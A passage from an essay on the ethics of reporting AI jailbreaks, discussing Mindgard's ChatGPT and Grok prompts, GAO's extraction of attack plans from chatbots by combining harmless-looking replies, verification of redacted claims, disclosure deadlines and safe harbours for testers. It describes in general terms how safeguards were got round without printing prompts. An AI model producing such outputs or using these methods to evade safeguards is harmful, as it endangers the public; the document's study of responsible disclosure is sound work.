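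A reporter covering Ana's joke can't replace the victims with volunteers, but can contact a representative of the victims' families before the story appears, leave out the names of the dead, and describe the joke instead of printing it.

Mindgard does worst at withholding the method, giving readers more help than the BBC or GAO did. The original prompt was already public and the researchers had changed only a word or two, so even a partial description would make the altered version much easier to find.

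### Checking a redacted claim

If a publisher withholds the prompt and most of the output, readers have to trust that the story is true. This is a serious objection to withholding them, particularly when the evidence comes from a company that sells security testing.

The best solution is for someone independent to check the full evidence in private. Axios did this in July for *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), after Mindgard found that its ChatGPT prompt also worked on Grok. Axios reviewed and tried the prompt, but Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed and supplied a video of the prompt working that weekend. Axios reported both results without printing the prompt.

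Axios' refusals don't disprove Mindgard's claim. If attempts are independent, a prompt that works one time in 20 would fail ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. The refusals do suggest that the prompt's success rate isn't close to 100 per cent. The story would be more informative if it gave the number of attempts by Mindgard and by Axios.

GAO's claim is also easier to believe than its redactions might suggest. Its staff asked outside experts about the plans, and the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate. The companies disputed parts of the report but conceded, against their own interest, that people can extract dangerous information from their products.

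Redaction prevents the public from answering some questions, such as whether an ordinary criminal would think of GAO's techniques. A researcher can reduce this problem by giving the full record to a regulator, a university or a second newsroom, so that someone with no stake in the result can examine it.

### Coaxed examples and ordinary use

Another objection is that a shocking example misleads readers about what the model normally does. Ben's cropped screenshot did this, and a newspaper can too.

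Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called the prompt in the ChatGPT case "perfectly innocent-looking". In a July post, Mindgard also stressed that the researchers never asked for violence or sex and that the images came of the model's "own volition", but it acknowledged that the prompt was an attempt to get past the model's restrictions. These statements are consistent, because a jailbreak prompt can look innocent. However, a reader who knows only that the prompt looked innocent may think that ordinary users are likely to get such images by accident. A fair report would explain that the prompt named no violent subject but that researchers had adapted it to get round the safeguards.

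GAO's tests show how much the choice of measure matters. Kevin Walsh of GAO told an interviewer that the agency had discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. According to the company, a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals, and a third got replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. GAO still obtained an attack plan. The company's figures classify each reply separately, but someone planning an attack can combine several replies that each look harmless. The figures suggest that the model usually responded safely, but they don't show that it would stop a determined person.

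The companies also objected that GAO had no control group to show whether someone could find the same material with a search engine. GAO accepts that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Without a control group, it is hard to know how much time the chatbots saved.

SpaceXAI added that GAO had used a paid American account, which it said had a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Reports should therefore give the test date, model version, account type and number of failed attempts.

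### When to tell the company

GAO tested the chatbots without telling their developers. This was sensible, because a company that knew about the test could have treated GAO's account differently. GAO gave the companies a chance to respond before publication, as fairness requires.

It is less clear how long the company should get before publication. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* mentions a 90-day deadline in one place and publication after 30 days in another. Mindgard may extend the deadline if the company is making progress, or act sooner if people are already exploiting the flaw. Mindgard told SpaceXAI about the Grok problem on June 12, received an automated response, and published on July 14, after 32 days. It published the earlier ChatGPT case only 22 days after telling OpenAI.

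Under the policy, public disclosures will also include guidance on reproducing the flaw. This custom comes from software security, where customers can use the details to check whether they are exposed and install a fix. ChatGPT's users can't fix the model, and a slightly changed prompt may still work after the company blocks the original. So a missed deadline is a good reason to tell the public that a flaw exists, but a weak reason to publish the prompt.

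But the company shouldn't be able to veto the story. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other firms' products, allows OpenAI to inform the public without the vendor's consent in certain circumstances. People who find flaws in ChatGPT can reasonably expect the same freedom.

### Protecting good-faith testers

Someone who tests a model without permission may break the company's ban on circumventing its safeguards, and could lose their account or be sued. Raw Story reports that one platform locked GAO's account, though only after the platform had supplied the information. A government agency can cope with a locked account more easily than a graduate student whose research depends on a single account.

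*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two commitments to people who test models in good faith and follow reasonable rules for disclosing what they find. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To stop ordinary abusers from claiming this protection, a company could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or offer a fair appeal to people it has suspended.

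Longpre, Klyman and colleagues went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposing standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a centre to pass reports on to every company affected. Such a centre could have helped in the Mindgard case. Mindgard told OpenAI about the prompt in May, discovered on June 11 that it worked on Grok, and reported this the next day.

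Companies have adopted only parts of this. According to the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing a draft. But OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", so it is unclear how far an uninvited tester can rely on that protection. SpaceXAI's exemption for approved testers doesn't help a reporter who needs to test Grok without warning the company. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe-harbour commitment for AI research that other companies can adopt.

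A company can waive only its own claims, however generous its commitment. It can't authorise a tester in England to make a sexual image of a woman who hasn't consented, or stop a survivor from suing over a false accusation. Protection for testing also shouldn't automatically cover publication. If Ana reports her jailbreak to the company, she has a good case for keeping her account. If she then posts the joke to amuse her followers, the families have the same complaint against her as they have against Ben.
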